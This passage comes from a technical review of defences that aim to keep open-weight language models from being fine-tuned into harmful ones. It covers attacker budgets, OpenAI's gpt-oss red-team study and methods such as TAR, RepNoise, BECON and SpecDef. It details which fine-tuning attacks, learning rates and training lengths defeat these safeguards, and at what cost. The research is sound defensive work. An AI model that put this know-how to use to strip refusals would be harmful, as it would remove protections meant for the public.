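*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies OC1 and OC3 to particular kinds of criminal, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes RAND's definition of OC2. The last column below shows how many chip-hours the whole budget would buy at the assumed $2 an hour.

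| Level | People | Time | Budget | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One amateur with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | 500 |
| OC2 | One person with broad information-security skills | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | 5,000 |
| OC3 | About ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | 500,000 |

OC5, the highest level, covers top-priority state operations comparable to 1,000 leading experts who work for years with up to $1 billion.

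Even the OC1 budget would cover the 9,000-example run more than 2,700 times, so an amateur is more likely to run out of skill or time than compute. An OC3 attacker could just about afford to pretrain the example's 8-billion-weight model, so the cost of pretraining a substitute becomes the limit.

RAND's definitions also don't cover quite the right skills, because a good hacker may know little about training models or about biology. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. These attributes can distinguish a biologist who has never trained a model from a programmer who has never worked in a laboratory, even if both have $10,000. Zhang wants developers to state these assumptions before testing a model, much as medical researchers publish an analysis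 plan before a trial. Otherwise, a developer could choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results.

People can also remove safeguards by accident, which RAND's scale doesn't cover. A company might fine-tune a model on customer-service conversations and weaken its refusals without noticing, or reinforcement learning might happen to reward unsafe behaviour (reward hacking). Both cases fall under Rosati and colleagues' safety regime, where there is no deliberate attacker. The relevant budget here is the length of an ordinary training run.

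Rosati and colleagues conclude that, against the motivated attackers of the security regime, even a defence that takes a substantial training budget to overcome would deter only those with little skill and few resources. It would not stop a state that wanted to develop weapons. Such a defence could therefore be useful against accidents and amateurs but offer almost no protection against an OC3 group.

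### OpenAI's seven-figure attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed a much larger budget than the 500 steps that Tamirisa and colleagues gave as an example. In 2025, they tried to make OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as a skilled and well-funded attacker could, before the company released it. They assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data and might spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but who lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model as capable as gpt-oss from scratch.

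A seven-figure budget starts at $1 million, the most that OC3 allows. That would be enough to pretrain the smaller, 8-billion-weight model in the example, so a threat model for that model would exclude an attacker with this budget.

OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests and filtered some hazardous material out of its pretraining data, but had not immunised the model against harmful fine-tuning. The study therefore measured what an attacker could gain, but could not show how long a defence would last. It was easy to reduce refusal rates to nearly zero, and the model could still answer difficult science questions afterwards.

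Wallace and colleagues then tried to increase the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity. They compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" risk under its Preparedness Framework. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The biology training produced clear gains, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. The trained model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but lower on the other in-house tests. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, its average score was similar to o3's.

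The cybersecurity training made little difference. The model improved slightly on professional-level challenges, but the change was within the margin of error. No model solved anything in simulated computer networks without hints. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals could not help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and mistakes with tools, so the model's general ability limited this attacker more than money did.

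According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either area. This is useful evidence about a strong attacker, but it does not establish the worst possible case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their specialist datasets were fairly small, that their tools were simple, and that further pretraining, including on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, might have increased the model's abilities more than reinforcement learning did.

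METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed the method and asked OpenAI to state what computing, skill and data it assumed a low-resource attacker would have, and the published study did so. But METR could not check the other half of the claim, because OpenAI did not disclose its threshold for "High" in biology. OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally in advance, but did not explain the reasons for them. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve its report, though METR says OpenAI's review did not change the report's conclusions.

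METR also noted that the study left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It gave the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. Someone else could then misuse that model without paying for any of the training. A defence against amateurs therefore also has to withstand retraining by the best-resourced person or company likely to publish an altered version.

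The study also shows that protecting one model can have limited value when attackers can use another. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned these other models for harm, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could get from them. If gpt-oss had been immunised, an attacker could still have started with another model for the abilities on which the others matched it. The comparison covers the open models available in mid-2025, so a release today would need a new one.

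### Why the same attack gets cheaper

A model's recovery time in steps stays the same after release, but those steps get cheaper as the cost of computing falls. If, for illustration, that cost halved every two and a half years, an attack that costs $10,000 on release would cost $2,500 after five years and $625 after ten. Even if the attacker learned nothing new, the attack would move from the top of the OC2 budget to well within the OC1 budget.

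Better software, such as LoRA, can lower the attacker's cost even if chip prices stay the same. Henderson and colleagues describe an open-source project that ran a Llama model with several billion weights on a laptop. Attackers can also share tools that let later attackers use a difficult method with less skill.

The other open models an attacker could use also improve over time. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models could reach the "High" level. An attacker may then get a harmful ability more easily by switching to a newer model than by attacking an old one for longer.

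A defender should therefore state both the budget a defence should withstand and how long it needs to last. At the illustrative rate above, a defence meant to hold for five years against an attacker with $10,000 would have to make the attack cost at least $40,000 on the day of release.

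## Defences trained against an expected attack

Most published defences include a stand-in for the attacker in the loss that the defender minimises before release. Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen of these methods, twelve of them from 2025 or later, and sorted them by their intended effect on an attack and by how they represent the attack during training.

### Anchoring and self-destruction

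An attacker who wants a harmful and capable model can fail because the model never becomes harmful enough, or because it loses its abilities during fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues use "anchoring" for defences that try to keep the model from becoming harmful, and "self-destruction" for defences that let it become harmful but try to make its abilities collapse. Twelve of the fifteen methods are mainly anchoring defences.

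In the notation used earlier, anchoring is meant to keep the harmfulness score f at or below the threshold φ. Self-destruction is meant to make the ability score g fall below g_min whenever f is above φ. Self-destruction therefore protects only against harms that require a capable model. An ordinary user, such as a company, could also ruin its own model if its training data happened to include some harmful examples.

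Henderson and colleagues called their models "self-destructing", but their method counts as anchoring because it tries to stop the model from learning one harmful task but leave its other abilities intact.

### Four kinds of loss

The formulas use θ for the model's weights and three basic losses. The harmful loss L_h is the average loss on harmful requests paired with answers that comply, so it falls as the model learns to comply. The capability loss L_c is the average loss on ordinary tasks, and L_s is the loss on harmful requests paired with refusals. Every defence includes an alignment loss, L_align = L_s + L_c, which keeps the released model safe and useful. Zloczower and colleagues found four templates for what the defender adds to it or does with it:

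| Template | What the defender minimises | Stand-in for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded perturbation | the maximum of L_align(θ + δ) over all δ in Δ, plus λL_c(θ) | A shift δ from a limited set Δ |
| Removal of harmful information | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ) | Training that relies on the model's internal representations at release |
| Simulated attack | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ is θ after a simulated attack | A short training run |
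| Coupling | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | Training that follows the slope of the harmful loss |

The symbols α, β and λ are numbers that set how much each part counts.

In the bounded-perturbation template, the defender finds the small shift that most damages the model's refusals and ordinary answers, then adjusts the weights so that even this shift does little damage. Vaccine applies the shifts to the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text, while other methods apply them to the weights.

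At best, this template forces the attacker to take a minimum number of training steps. Suppose refusals survive any change to the weights up to a distance of 1, and no step moves the weights by more than 0.01. The attacker then needs at least 100 steps to leave the protected region. In general, recovery time is at least the radius of the region divided by the longest step. The template offers no protection beyond that radius, and even the 100 steps aren't guaranteed, because trainers can only search for the worst shift approximately.

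The simulated-attack template can produce either an anchoring defence or a self-destruction defence, depending on the penalty R. If R penalises a model that has stopped refusing after the simulated attack, the method is an anchoring defence. CTRAP uses the template for self-destruction. It simulates one harmful training step, then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token.

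### MLAC and the simulated attack

The method of Henderson and colleagues, Meta-Learned Adversarial Censoring (MLAC), repeatedly attacks a model and changes its starting weights so that the same attack would have gone worse. The model has a shared body, which turns text into numerical features, and a small "head" for each task, which turns the features into an answer. One round of training works like this:

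1. The defender copies the body, attaches a head for the harmful task, and trains both on harmful data for K steps.
2. After each step, the defender measures the harmful loss on a separate batch of examples.
3. The defender measures how well the original, unattacked body does on an ordinary task.
4. The defender changes the original body to lower the ordinary loss and raise the average harmful loss from the simulated attack.
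5. The defender improves the simulated attacker's starting head and learning rate, so that the next attack is stronger.

If ℓ_d is the ordinary loss and ℓ_k is the harmful loss after k steps of the attack, the body's update tries to minimise

ℓ_d − (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_K) / K

The simulated training steps matter because two models can behave identically before an attack and respond to it differently, as the earlier toy model showed. Its starting weights (0, 1) and (0, 0.1) both give a loss of 0.5, but one step of size 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.405 from (0, 1) and only to 0.499 from (0, 0.1). A defender who simulates that step would choose (0, 0.1), but would have no reason to prefer either model after measuring only the loss before the attack.

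In a task with two possible answers, a model trained with MLAC can reach a very high loss by confidently giving the wrong answer every time. An attacker could then get the right answers by reversing every output. Henderson and colleagues therefore rescale the simulated attacker's outputs in the way most favourable to the attacker before measuring its loss, a step that slightly improved protection.

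Their 2022 experiment used the biographies described earlier. The harmful task was identifying the subject's gender, and the ordinary task was identifying their profession. They ran 50,000 rounds of MLAC on BERT-Tiny. The test attacker then had a small sample of biographies, 50 tuning runs, and up to 1,000 training steps per run. They repeated the whole attack six times with different samples.

At every training set size tested, the MLAC model learned the harmful task about as well as a randomly initialised model trained on the same examples. Starting from the MLAC model therefore gave an attacker almost no data advantage, which was the goal.

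The number of simulated steps, K, made a large difference. Adversarial censoring, an older method equivalent to MLAC with K = 0 and no rescaling, gave no visible protection after fine-tuning. With K = 16, MLAC's protection lasted through attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

The protected model could still identify professions, and with few examples it did better than the ordinary BERT-Tiny. But MLAC had already trained it on professions, so Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the protected model. They did not check whether it could still learn other harmless tasks. The attacker's biographies also came from the same collection as the defender's, so the experiment did not show whether the protection would hold with data from elsewhere.

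### TAR and the 500-step attacker

In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues applied the idea to Llama 3, a chat model with 8 billion weights. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), is meant to resist the compute-limited attacker described earlier, who can run, for example, 500 fine-tuning steps. They did not consider attackers who try to trick the model through prompts alone.

TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to survive fine-tuning. To restrict dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues first trained the model to replace its internal representations of hazardous text with random ones. They then ran 750 rounds of further training. In each round, they simulated a 64-step attack, measured the damage at several points, and updated the starting weights to reduce it. A separate loss term kept the model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they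 had been.

Calculating exactly how each starting weight affects the result of 64 training steps would take too much computation for a model of this size. TAR approximates this by calculating the gradient at the attacked weights and applying it directly to the starting weights, as if the attack would shift any nearby starting point by the same amount.

TAR also changes the goal of the simulated attack. MLAC raises the attacker's loss, but when Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on a language model, it learned to make the loss jump in the first few steps and left it low later on. TAR instead maximises the entropy of the model's predictions after the attack. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability across possible tokens:

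H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Here p_i is the probability of token i. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so entropy is highest, at about 11.76, when each has the same probability and the model's predictions are no better than random guesses. With this goal, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the model with 26 attacks in biology and 24 each in chemistry and cybersecurity, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. The hazardous knowledge scores come from the relevant part of WMDP, where guessing scores 25, and the general knowledge scores come from MMLU without the subjects related to the hazard.

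| Subject | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR | Hazardous knowledge, undefended | Hazardous knowledge, TAR before attack | Hazardous knowledge, TAR after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3 | 54.7 | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 68.2 | 56.5 | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 | 60.7 | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

On average, the attacks recovered much less knowledge than they did from models treated with four other unlearning methods, which scored between 61 and 66 per cent in biology after attack. Most of the difference came from the training against simulated attacks. With only the initial safeguard, the biology score rose to 61.6 per cent after attack.

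But an attacker can choose the best attack and ignore the average. Of the 26 biology attacks, 18 left the score at 30 per cent or below, two raised it to 43 or 44, and six raised it to between 52 and 68. The best attack therefore recovered almost all of the undefended model's 70.5 per cent within the 500-step budget. If the harm threshold were 60 per cent on WMDP-Bio, TAR would not be weakly resistant to this set of attacks. The chemistry and cybersecurity results were more encouraging because no attack raised the score above 38 per cent, but the undefended model also scored much lower on those subjects.

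The budget was small. If each of the 64 examples in a batch had 256 tokens, 500 steps would process about 8.2 million tokens. At the chip speed and rental price assumed in the previous section, that would take about 16 minutes and cost about 55 cents.

TAR did less to protect refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to keep preferring refusals over harmful answers after a simulated attack, then fine-tuned it for ten passes over 541 harmful conversations. Across five such attacks, the model complied with an average of 63.9 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a test that includes jailbreak prompts, compared with 72.5 per cent for Llama 3 with only its usual refusal training. Before any attack, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak than Llama 3, complying with 31.4 per cent of requests against 14.7 per cent.

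The defence substantially reduced the models' ordinary abilities. General knowledge scores fell by 10.6 points on average across the three subjects, and the version for refusals dropped from 8.1 to 6.3 on MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of 10. Giving the simulated attacks less weight in training preserves more ability but weakens resistance. In biology, a lower weight kept general knowledge at 62.5 per cent, but the average score after attack rose to 39.9.

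Harmless fine-tuning still worked, at least in economics. Two passes over economics texts raised the biology-protected model's score in that subject from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent, while its WMDP-Bio score rose only from 28.1 to 30.1. When an attack failed, the model's general knowledge usually ended up low as well, so TAR partly self-destructs in practice, although it was designed as an anchoring method. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that harmless users would have to keep hazardous text out of their training data or risk a poor model.

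The biology version of MLAC, adapted to Llama 3 for comparison, did worse than TAR on both general and hazardous knowledge. It scored 49.1 per cent on general knowledge, and its score on hazardous knowledge rose to 50.6 per cent after attack.

### RepNoise and the removal of harmful information

Fine-tuning is quick partly because a model's activations already distinguish between topics, intentions and types of answer, which training can build on. RepNoise, also from 2024, tries to remove those distinctions for harmful text, without simulating an attack. Zloczower and colleagues class it as an anchoring method because it is meant to leave little useful information for the attacker's training to use.

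The defender runs harmful questions and answers through the model and records the activations at every layer. RepNoise compares these with random vectors drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average similarity among activations) + (average similarity among random vectors) − 2 × (average similarity between activations and random vectors)

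Suppose the activations for harmful texts have an average similarity of 0.8 with each other, the random vectors have an average similarity of 0.2 with each other, and the average similarity between the two groups is 0.1. MMD² is then 0.8 + 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. If training scatters the activations until all three averages are 0.2, MMD² falls to zero, and by this measure the activations look like noise.

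Training lowers this discrepancy, the R_purge term in the template, at each layer. It also raises the loss on harmful answers by subtracting βL_h, and keeps the ordinary alignment loss, L_align, low to protect refusals and ordinary ability.

RepNoise was designed for an attacker who can run only a limited number of training steps. In the *Representation Noising* tests described earlier, which used up to 10,000 BeaverTails examples, the RepNoise model ended up far less harmful than the undefended one. Tamirisa and colleagues gave the defended Llama 2 model's MT-Bench score as 6.2 but gave no score for the undefended version, so their result doesn't show how much RepNoise reduced the model's ability.

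RepNoise relies on an attacker having to work with the representations in the released model. But fine-tuning can change the layers that produce those representations as well as the layers that use them. The RepNoise loss does not measure how quickly training could rebuild the distinctions it removes. Simulated attacks address this gap, at least for as many steps as the defender simulates.

### SEAM and the coupling trap

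SEAM, a 2026 method by Wang, Zhu and Wang, aims to make a model self-destruct under harmful fine-tuning. According to Zloczower and colleagues, it trains the model to refuse, raises its loss on harmful data, and makes the gradients of the harmful and ordinary losses point in opposing directions. A gradient lists the slope of the loss for each weight and determines the direction of a training step.

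Write g_h for the gradient of the harmful loss and g_c for the gradient of the capability loss. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. SEAM trains the model to make this cosine as low as possible. An attacker's step with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηg_h, and for a small step the two losses change by about

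change in L_h ≈ −η|g_h|²

change in L_c ≈ −η|g_h||g_c| × cosine

where |g| is the length of a gradient. Suppose |g_h| is 2, |g_c| is 1, the cosine is −0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01. The step lowers the harmful loss by 0.04 and raises the capability loss by 0.01. If the cosine had been +0.5, the same step would have lowered both.

Because the arrangement is symmetric, a small step on ordinary data lowers the capability loss and raises the harmful loss. Harmless fine-tuning therefore shouldn't trigger the trap, as long as the user's data resemble the ordinary data the defender chose.

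SEAM is trained against an attacker who follows the gradient of harmful data similar to the defender's. Its loss does not simulate a fine-tuning run or specify a number of steps. It also controls the angle between the harmful and ordinary gradients but not their lengths, and a well-trained model may have a short ordinary gradient because small changes can no longer improve it much. If |g_c| were 0.1 in the example, the capability loss would rise by only 0.001, a tenth as much. The damage could still grow later in the attack, depending on how both gradients change as the weights move. SEAM works only if ability falls below g_min by the time harmfulness passes φ and stays below g_min afterwards, which cannot be established from the angle at release.

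SDD, another coupling method, trains the model to respond to harmful questions with fluent, helpful answers to unrelated questions. An attacker who wants relevant answers has to undo this training, and the defender hopes that doing so will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

### Can protection outlast the simulated attack?

These methods offer weak resistance, although their descriptions often sound like prevention. Henderson and colleagues write that MLAC aims to eliminate any useful information about the harmful task, even after fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues want safeguards that attackers "cannot remove" after hundreds of steps. The training rewards resistance to something much more limited, such as 16 or 64 simulated steps, a bounded shift, or the gradient at release. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge in their list of limitations that attackers can eventually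 get around TAR.

Zloczower and colleagues make the stronger claim that enough training will always take the model outside the conditions the defence was built for, and that the protection then no longer applies. A safer conclusion is that the protection is no longer guaranteed. In the toy model, a 16-step simulation with a step size of 0.1 ends with a loss of 0.498 if both weights start at 0.01, and 0.5 if both start at 0. These losses are nearly the same, but the model that starts at 0.01 learns the task by step 57, while the model that starts at 0 never does under plain gradient descent. Training against a short simulated attack can therefore produce a model that resists for much longer than the simulation lasts, but the defender cannot tell from the simulation whether it has.

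Defenders can reply that their methods have generalised beyond the attacks used in training. MLAC simulated attacks of 16 steps and resisted attacks of up to 1,000. When Tamirisa and colleagues attacked an ordinary unlearned model, its loss took fewer than 20 steps to fall to the level at which knowledge returns. In one attack on TAR, the loss stayed high for all 1,000 steps. TAR's resistance also lasted longer as they increased the simulated attack from 8 steps to 64. Two attacks with biology texts that were not used in TAR's training left the WMDP-Bio score at 24 per cent, no better than guessing.

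Training against one kind of attack can protect against others. An early version of TAR was vulnerable to an attack that its simulations had left out. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of that attack to the simulations, the average score after two 500-step attacks of the same kind fell from 58.7 to 29.7 per cent. The average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9 to 35.2 per cent, which implies that the average for the other 24 fell by about 8 points.

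However, TAR's protection extended more reliably to longer attacks and new texts than to new ways of training. Every simulated biology attack trained all the model's weights, at one of two learning rates. The six most successful test attacks used a learning rate, a schedule or a form of adapter training that the simulations had not included, although several other unfamiliar settings did not help the attacker. The 26 attacks were also not a fully independent test, because Tamirisa and colleagues added some of them after those attacks had broken earlier versions of the method.

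The claim about length also needed a correction. After other researchers found that results at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the training examples, Tamirisa and colleagues found that a software default had limited their tests to orders already used in TAR's training. In five corrected runs, the attacker's loss stayed on its plateau for 500 steps and then varied much more from run to run. So there is fairly good evidence that TAR's resistance to that attack generalises from 64 steps to 500, but only weak evidence that it lasts for 1,000.

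A better test would train the same defence against simulated attacks of several lengths, then continue each real attack until the model passes the harm threshold. If recovery time only rises in proportion to the simulated length, the defender must train more for every extra step of protection. TAR used 48,000 simulated steps (750 rounds of 64) for protection that was consistent for about 500 steps. If recovery time rises much faster than the simulated length, a defender could train enough to withstand a fairly large attack budget.

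Someone other than the defender should choose the test attacks, which should include data and training settings missing from the attacks simulated during training. The evaluation should report the attack that needs the fewest resources to leave the model both harmful and capable, along with the resources the same attack needs on an undefended model.

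## Defences that slow optimisation, and their proven limit

Instead of training against a simulated attack, some defences try to reshape the loss around the released weights so that further training makes little progress or ruins the model. Mathematicians have long studied how the shape of a loss affects the speed of gradient descent, so these defences have more theory behind them than most. The theory also lets researchers prove that one kind of slowing is easy to undo.

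### Why curvature limits training speed

Curvature measures how fast the loss's slope changes as the weights move, and it differs from one direction to another. The Hessian is a square table of this curvature, with one row and one column for each weight. Each entry gives how fast the slope for one weight changes as another weight moves. For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to estimate its main features without calculating the whole table.

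The Hessian's most important features are its largest and smallest singular values, σ_max and σ_min. When the loss curves upwards in every direction, these are the largest and smallest curvatures in any direction. The smoothness constant, L, is an upper limit on curvature everywhere. A gradient step always lowers the loss if the learning rate is below 2/L, and the standard safe choice is 1/L. In the earlier example, (w − 5)², L is 2, so this choice gives a learning rate of 0.5, which takes w from 3 to the best value, 5, in one step.

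With more than one weight, the steepest direction limits the learning rate for all of them. Consider the loss

½(1000x² + y²)

which is lowest when x and y are both zero. The curvature is 1,000 along x and 1 along y, so the safe learning rate is 0.001. The slope for x is 1000x, so one step changes x by −0.001 × 1000x and takes it to zero. The slope for y is only y, so each step multiplies y by 0.999. Shrinking y tenfold takes about 2,300 steps. A learning rate of 0.1 would be fine for y alone, but it would multiply x by −99 at every step.

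The condition number, κ, measures this imbalance:

κ = σ_max / σ_min

Here κ is 1,000. If the loss curves upwards everywhere and the learning rate is 1/L, a standard result says that

squared distance after t steps ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t × squared distance at the start

The distance is from the current weights to the best ones. One step is enough when κ is 1, but when κ is 1,000, each step shrinks the limit on the squared distance by only 0.1 per cent.

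### Slow guarantees and slow training

This result is an upper bound, so training will do at least this well but could do much better.

In the example, the bound guarantees a tenfold reduction in distance only after about 4,600 steps. If the error is entirely along y, the reduction actually takes about 2,300 steps, because each step multiplies the squared distance by 0.999², which shrinks it about twice as fast as the bound requires. If the error is entirely along x, it takes one step, even though the condition number is 1,000 in both cases.

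The difference is just as large if success depends on the loss. Starting from x = 1 and y = 1, the loss falls from 500.5 to about 0.5 after one step, even though y has barely moved. If the model became harmful when its loss fell below 1, its recovery time would be a single step.

A certificate of resistance therefore needs a lower bound on the harmful loss that remains after t steps, and this bound must hold for every attack in the stated family. A bound for plain gradient descent does not cover momentum methods, which carry part of each step into the next and can reduce the steps needed from roughly κ to roughly √κ, or from 1,000 to about 32 in this example. Newton's method, which divides out the curvature, solves the same example in one step. The exact method is impractical for large language models, but some optimisers approximate it.

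### Condition numbers in linear models

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* works out the theory for a case simple enough to analyse fully. The model multiplies its input by a matrix θ to produce features, and an attacker trains a linear classifier on those features with a squared loss. Apart from a constant, the Hessian for the attacker's training is

H = θᵀKθ

where K is the data's covariance matrix, which records how strongly the inputs vary in each direction. The defender can choose θ to raise κ for harmful data and lower it for ordinary data.

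Suppose the inputs have two independent features. In the ordinary data, the first has a strength of 100 and the second has 1, while the harmful data has the reverse. Both tasks start with a condition number of 100. If θ multiplies the first feature by 0.1, its strength falls by a factor of 100. The ordinary task then has strengths of 1 and 1, so its condition number falls to 1. The harmful task has strengths of 0.01 and 100, so its condition number rises to 10,000.

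This works because the two datasets vary most in different directions. If their main directions match in the same order, no choice of θ can make harmful training harder while making ordinary training easier. The formula for H also leaves out the labels. Two tasks with the same inputs but different answers, such as complying with a set of requests and refusing them, would therefore have identical condition numbers in this linear setting. This is a problem for language models, where a dangerous request and a legitimate one may have almost the same wording.

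To find a suitable θ, the defender adds two penalties to ordinary training. The penalty for the harmful task is

2 / (average squared singular value − smallest squared singular value)

One penalty is 0.5 for singular values of 3 and 1, and about 0.04 for 10 and 1, so reducing it pushes the values apart. The other penalty pulls the singular values for the ordinary task together. The paper proves that, under mild conditions and with small enough steps, each penalty alone always moves the condition number in the intended direction. It also reports that the method worked on two deep image classifiers, ResNet and ViT, which the theory does not cover.

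Even in the linear case, the guarantee covers the condition number, not the attacker's success. If θ is invertible, the immunised features contain the same information as the input. An attacker with a modest number of features can also calculate the best linear classifier directly, without gradient steps. A high condition number may make that calculation less precise, but cannot make it take 10,000 times as long.

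### Why BECON adds plateaus

Nguyen and colleagues base their method, BECON, on the objection about upper bounds. They argue that a high condition number is necessary but not sufficient for slow training, and that the slopes of the harmful loss must also be small.

The toy model from earlier, with loss ½(ab − 1)², supports the emphasis on slopes. Its condition number is about 2.6 at the starting weights (0, 1) and almost exactly 1 at (0.01, 0.01), which would suggest faster training from the second start. But with a step size of 0.1, training took 13 steps to reach the target from the first start and 57 from the second, where the gradient's length is about 0.014 instead of 1. Training in this model can therefore be slow without a high condition number. The model's loss does not curve upwards in every direction, and neither does the loss of a typical neural network.

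Nguyen and colleagues prove both an upper and a lower bound for losses that do curve upwards everywhere. For most usable learning rates, the lower bound has the form

remaining loss ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^(3t) × starting loss − slope term

Both losses are measured relative to the lowest possible value. The slope term grows with the learning rate and the squared lengths of the gradients the attacker encounters. The published formula omits the gradient at the released weights from this term. That gradient must be included, because without it the bound is false for the two-direction example, where the first step removes 99.9 per cent of the loss.

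The lower bound is the right kind of result for a certificate, but a defender can't yet use it as one. With κ at 1,000, the first part of the bound falls to 5 per cent of the starting loss after 1,000 steps, so κ would have to be much larger than the number of steps the model must withstand. The slope term depends on gradients throughout the attack, but BECON controls them only around the released weights. The proof also assumes gradient descent on the whole dataset at once, whereas the open-weight experiments used LoRA and AdamW, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

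BECON adds three terms to ordinary refusal training. The plateau term compares the harmful loss at the current weights with the loss after a short step of length ρ down the harmful slope. For a small step,

drop in harmful loss ≈ ρ × length of the harmful gradient

If ρ is 0.1 and the gradient's length is 2, the loss drops by about 0.2. Training reduces this drop and gives the most weight to the examples whose losses change most.

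The other two terms are meant to raise the condition number without calculating the Hessian. The defender splits each batch of harmful examples into smaller groups and measures the gradient for each group. The longest gradient gives a lower limit on the largest curvature in an approximate Hessian, and the shortest gives an upper limit on its smallest non-zero curvature. BECON lengthens the longest gradient and shortens the shortest. The lengthening conflicts somewhat with the plateau term, which is meant to shorten the harmful gradient. All the terms can still work together if the groups' gradients point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged.

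The plateau term does most of the work. In a simulated fine-tuning service, Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 1,000 examples, of which 80 per cent were school mathematics problems and 20 per cent were harmful. They measured how many answers to malicious prompts a moderation model flagged as harmful:

| Training before release | Harmful answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 23.9% |
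| With the condition-number terms | 20.1% |
| With the plateau term | 10.4% |
| With both (BECON) | 3.7% |

BECON had the lowest harmful score in eight of nine combinations of model and harmless task. It was also effective in a short relearning test on an unlearned Zephyr model. After three epochs, WMDP-Bio accuracy rose from 26 to 51 per cent without BECON but stayed at 26 per cent with it. In a separate comparison with 60 relearning examples, accuracy reached 63 per cent without BECON and 36 per cent with it.

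The protection was much weaker against an attacker with the weights and purely harmful data. Nguyen and colleagues trained three immunised versions of Llama 2 on harmful BeaverTails examples and recorded the percentage of harmful answers:

| Defence | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
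| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

BECON was best after five and ten epochs, but RepNoise was better after 20, and by 100 epochs the three defences were within about 3 points of each other. Nguyen and colleagues write that BECON continues to resist many of the attacks that lasted 75 to 100 epochs. It did so only in the weak sense of scoring slightly better than the other defences, since more than half its answers were harmful.

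An attacker may be able to raise the learning rate instead of training for longer. When Nguyen and colleagues raised it from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, BECON's harmful score rose from 1 to 34 per cent, and at 5 × 10⁻⁴ it reached 55 per cent. These runs appear to have lasted only five epochs. A higher learning rate does not increase the compute a run needs, so a defence that depends on a low one offers little protection against someone who can make several attempts.

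The model kept most of its ordinary abilities. Its score fell by half a point on MMLU, 4.6 points on a school science test and 3.7 on a test of everyday reasoning. It also learned school mathematics slightly less well. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it, and say this agrees with their theorem.

### How SpecDef makes training diverge

Rosati and colleagues' study of convergence-rate control introduces SpecDef (spectral deformation), which steepens the loss instead of flattening it into a plateau. The loss becomes so steep in some directions that ordinary training steps overshoot and wreck the model.

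SpecDef changes the singular values of the weight matrices, which are different from those of the Hessian. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches or shrinks its input in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a number α. It then adds another layer that shrinks the same directions by the same factor, so the model's outputs don't change.

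The toy model shows why this affects training. Its output is abX, so multiplying a by α and dividing b by α leaves every output the same. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.125. The table shows the loss after one step with a learning rate of 0.1:

| α | a | b | Output before training | Loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5X | 0.095 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.167 | 0.5X | 0.001 |
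| 10 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5X | 10.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.5X | more than 1 billion |

The slope for b is multiplied by a, so inflating a makes b move further. When α is 3, the larger step happens to land near the answer and training speeds up, but when α is 10 or more, the step overshoots and the loss goes up.

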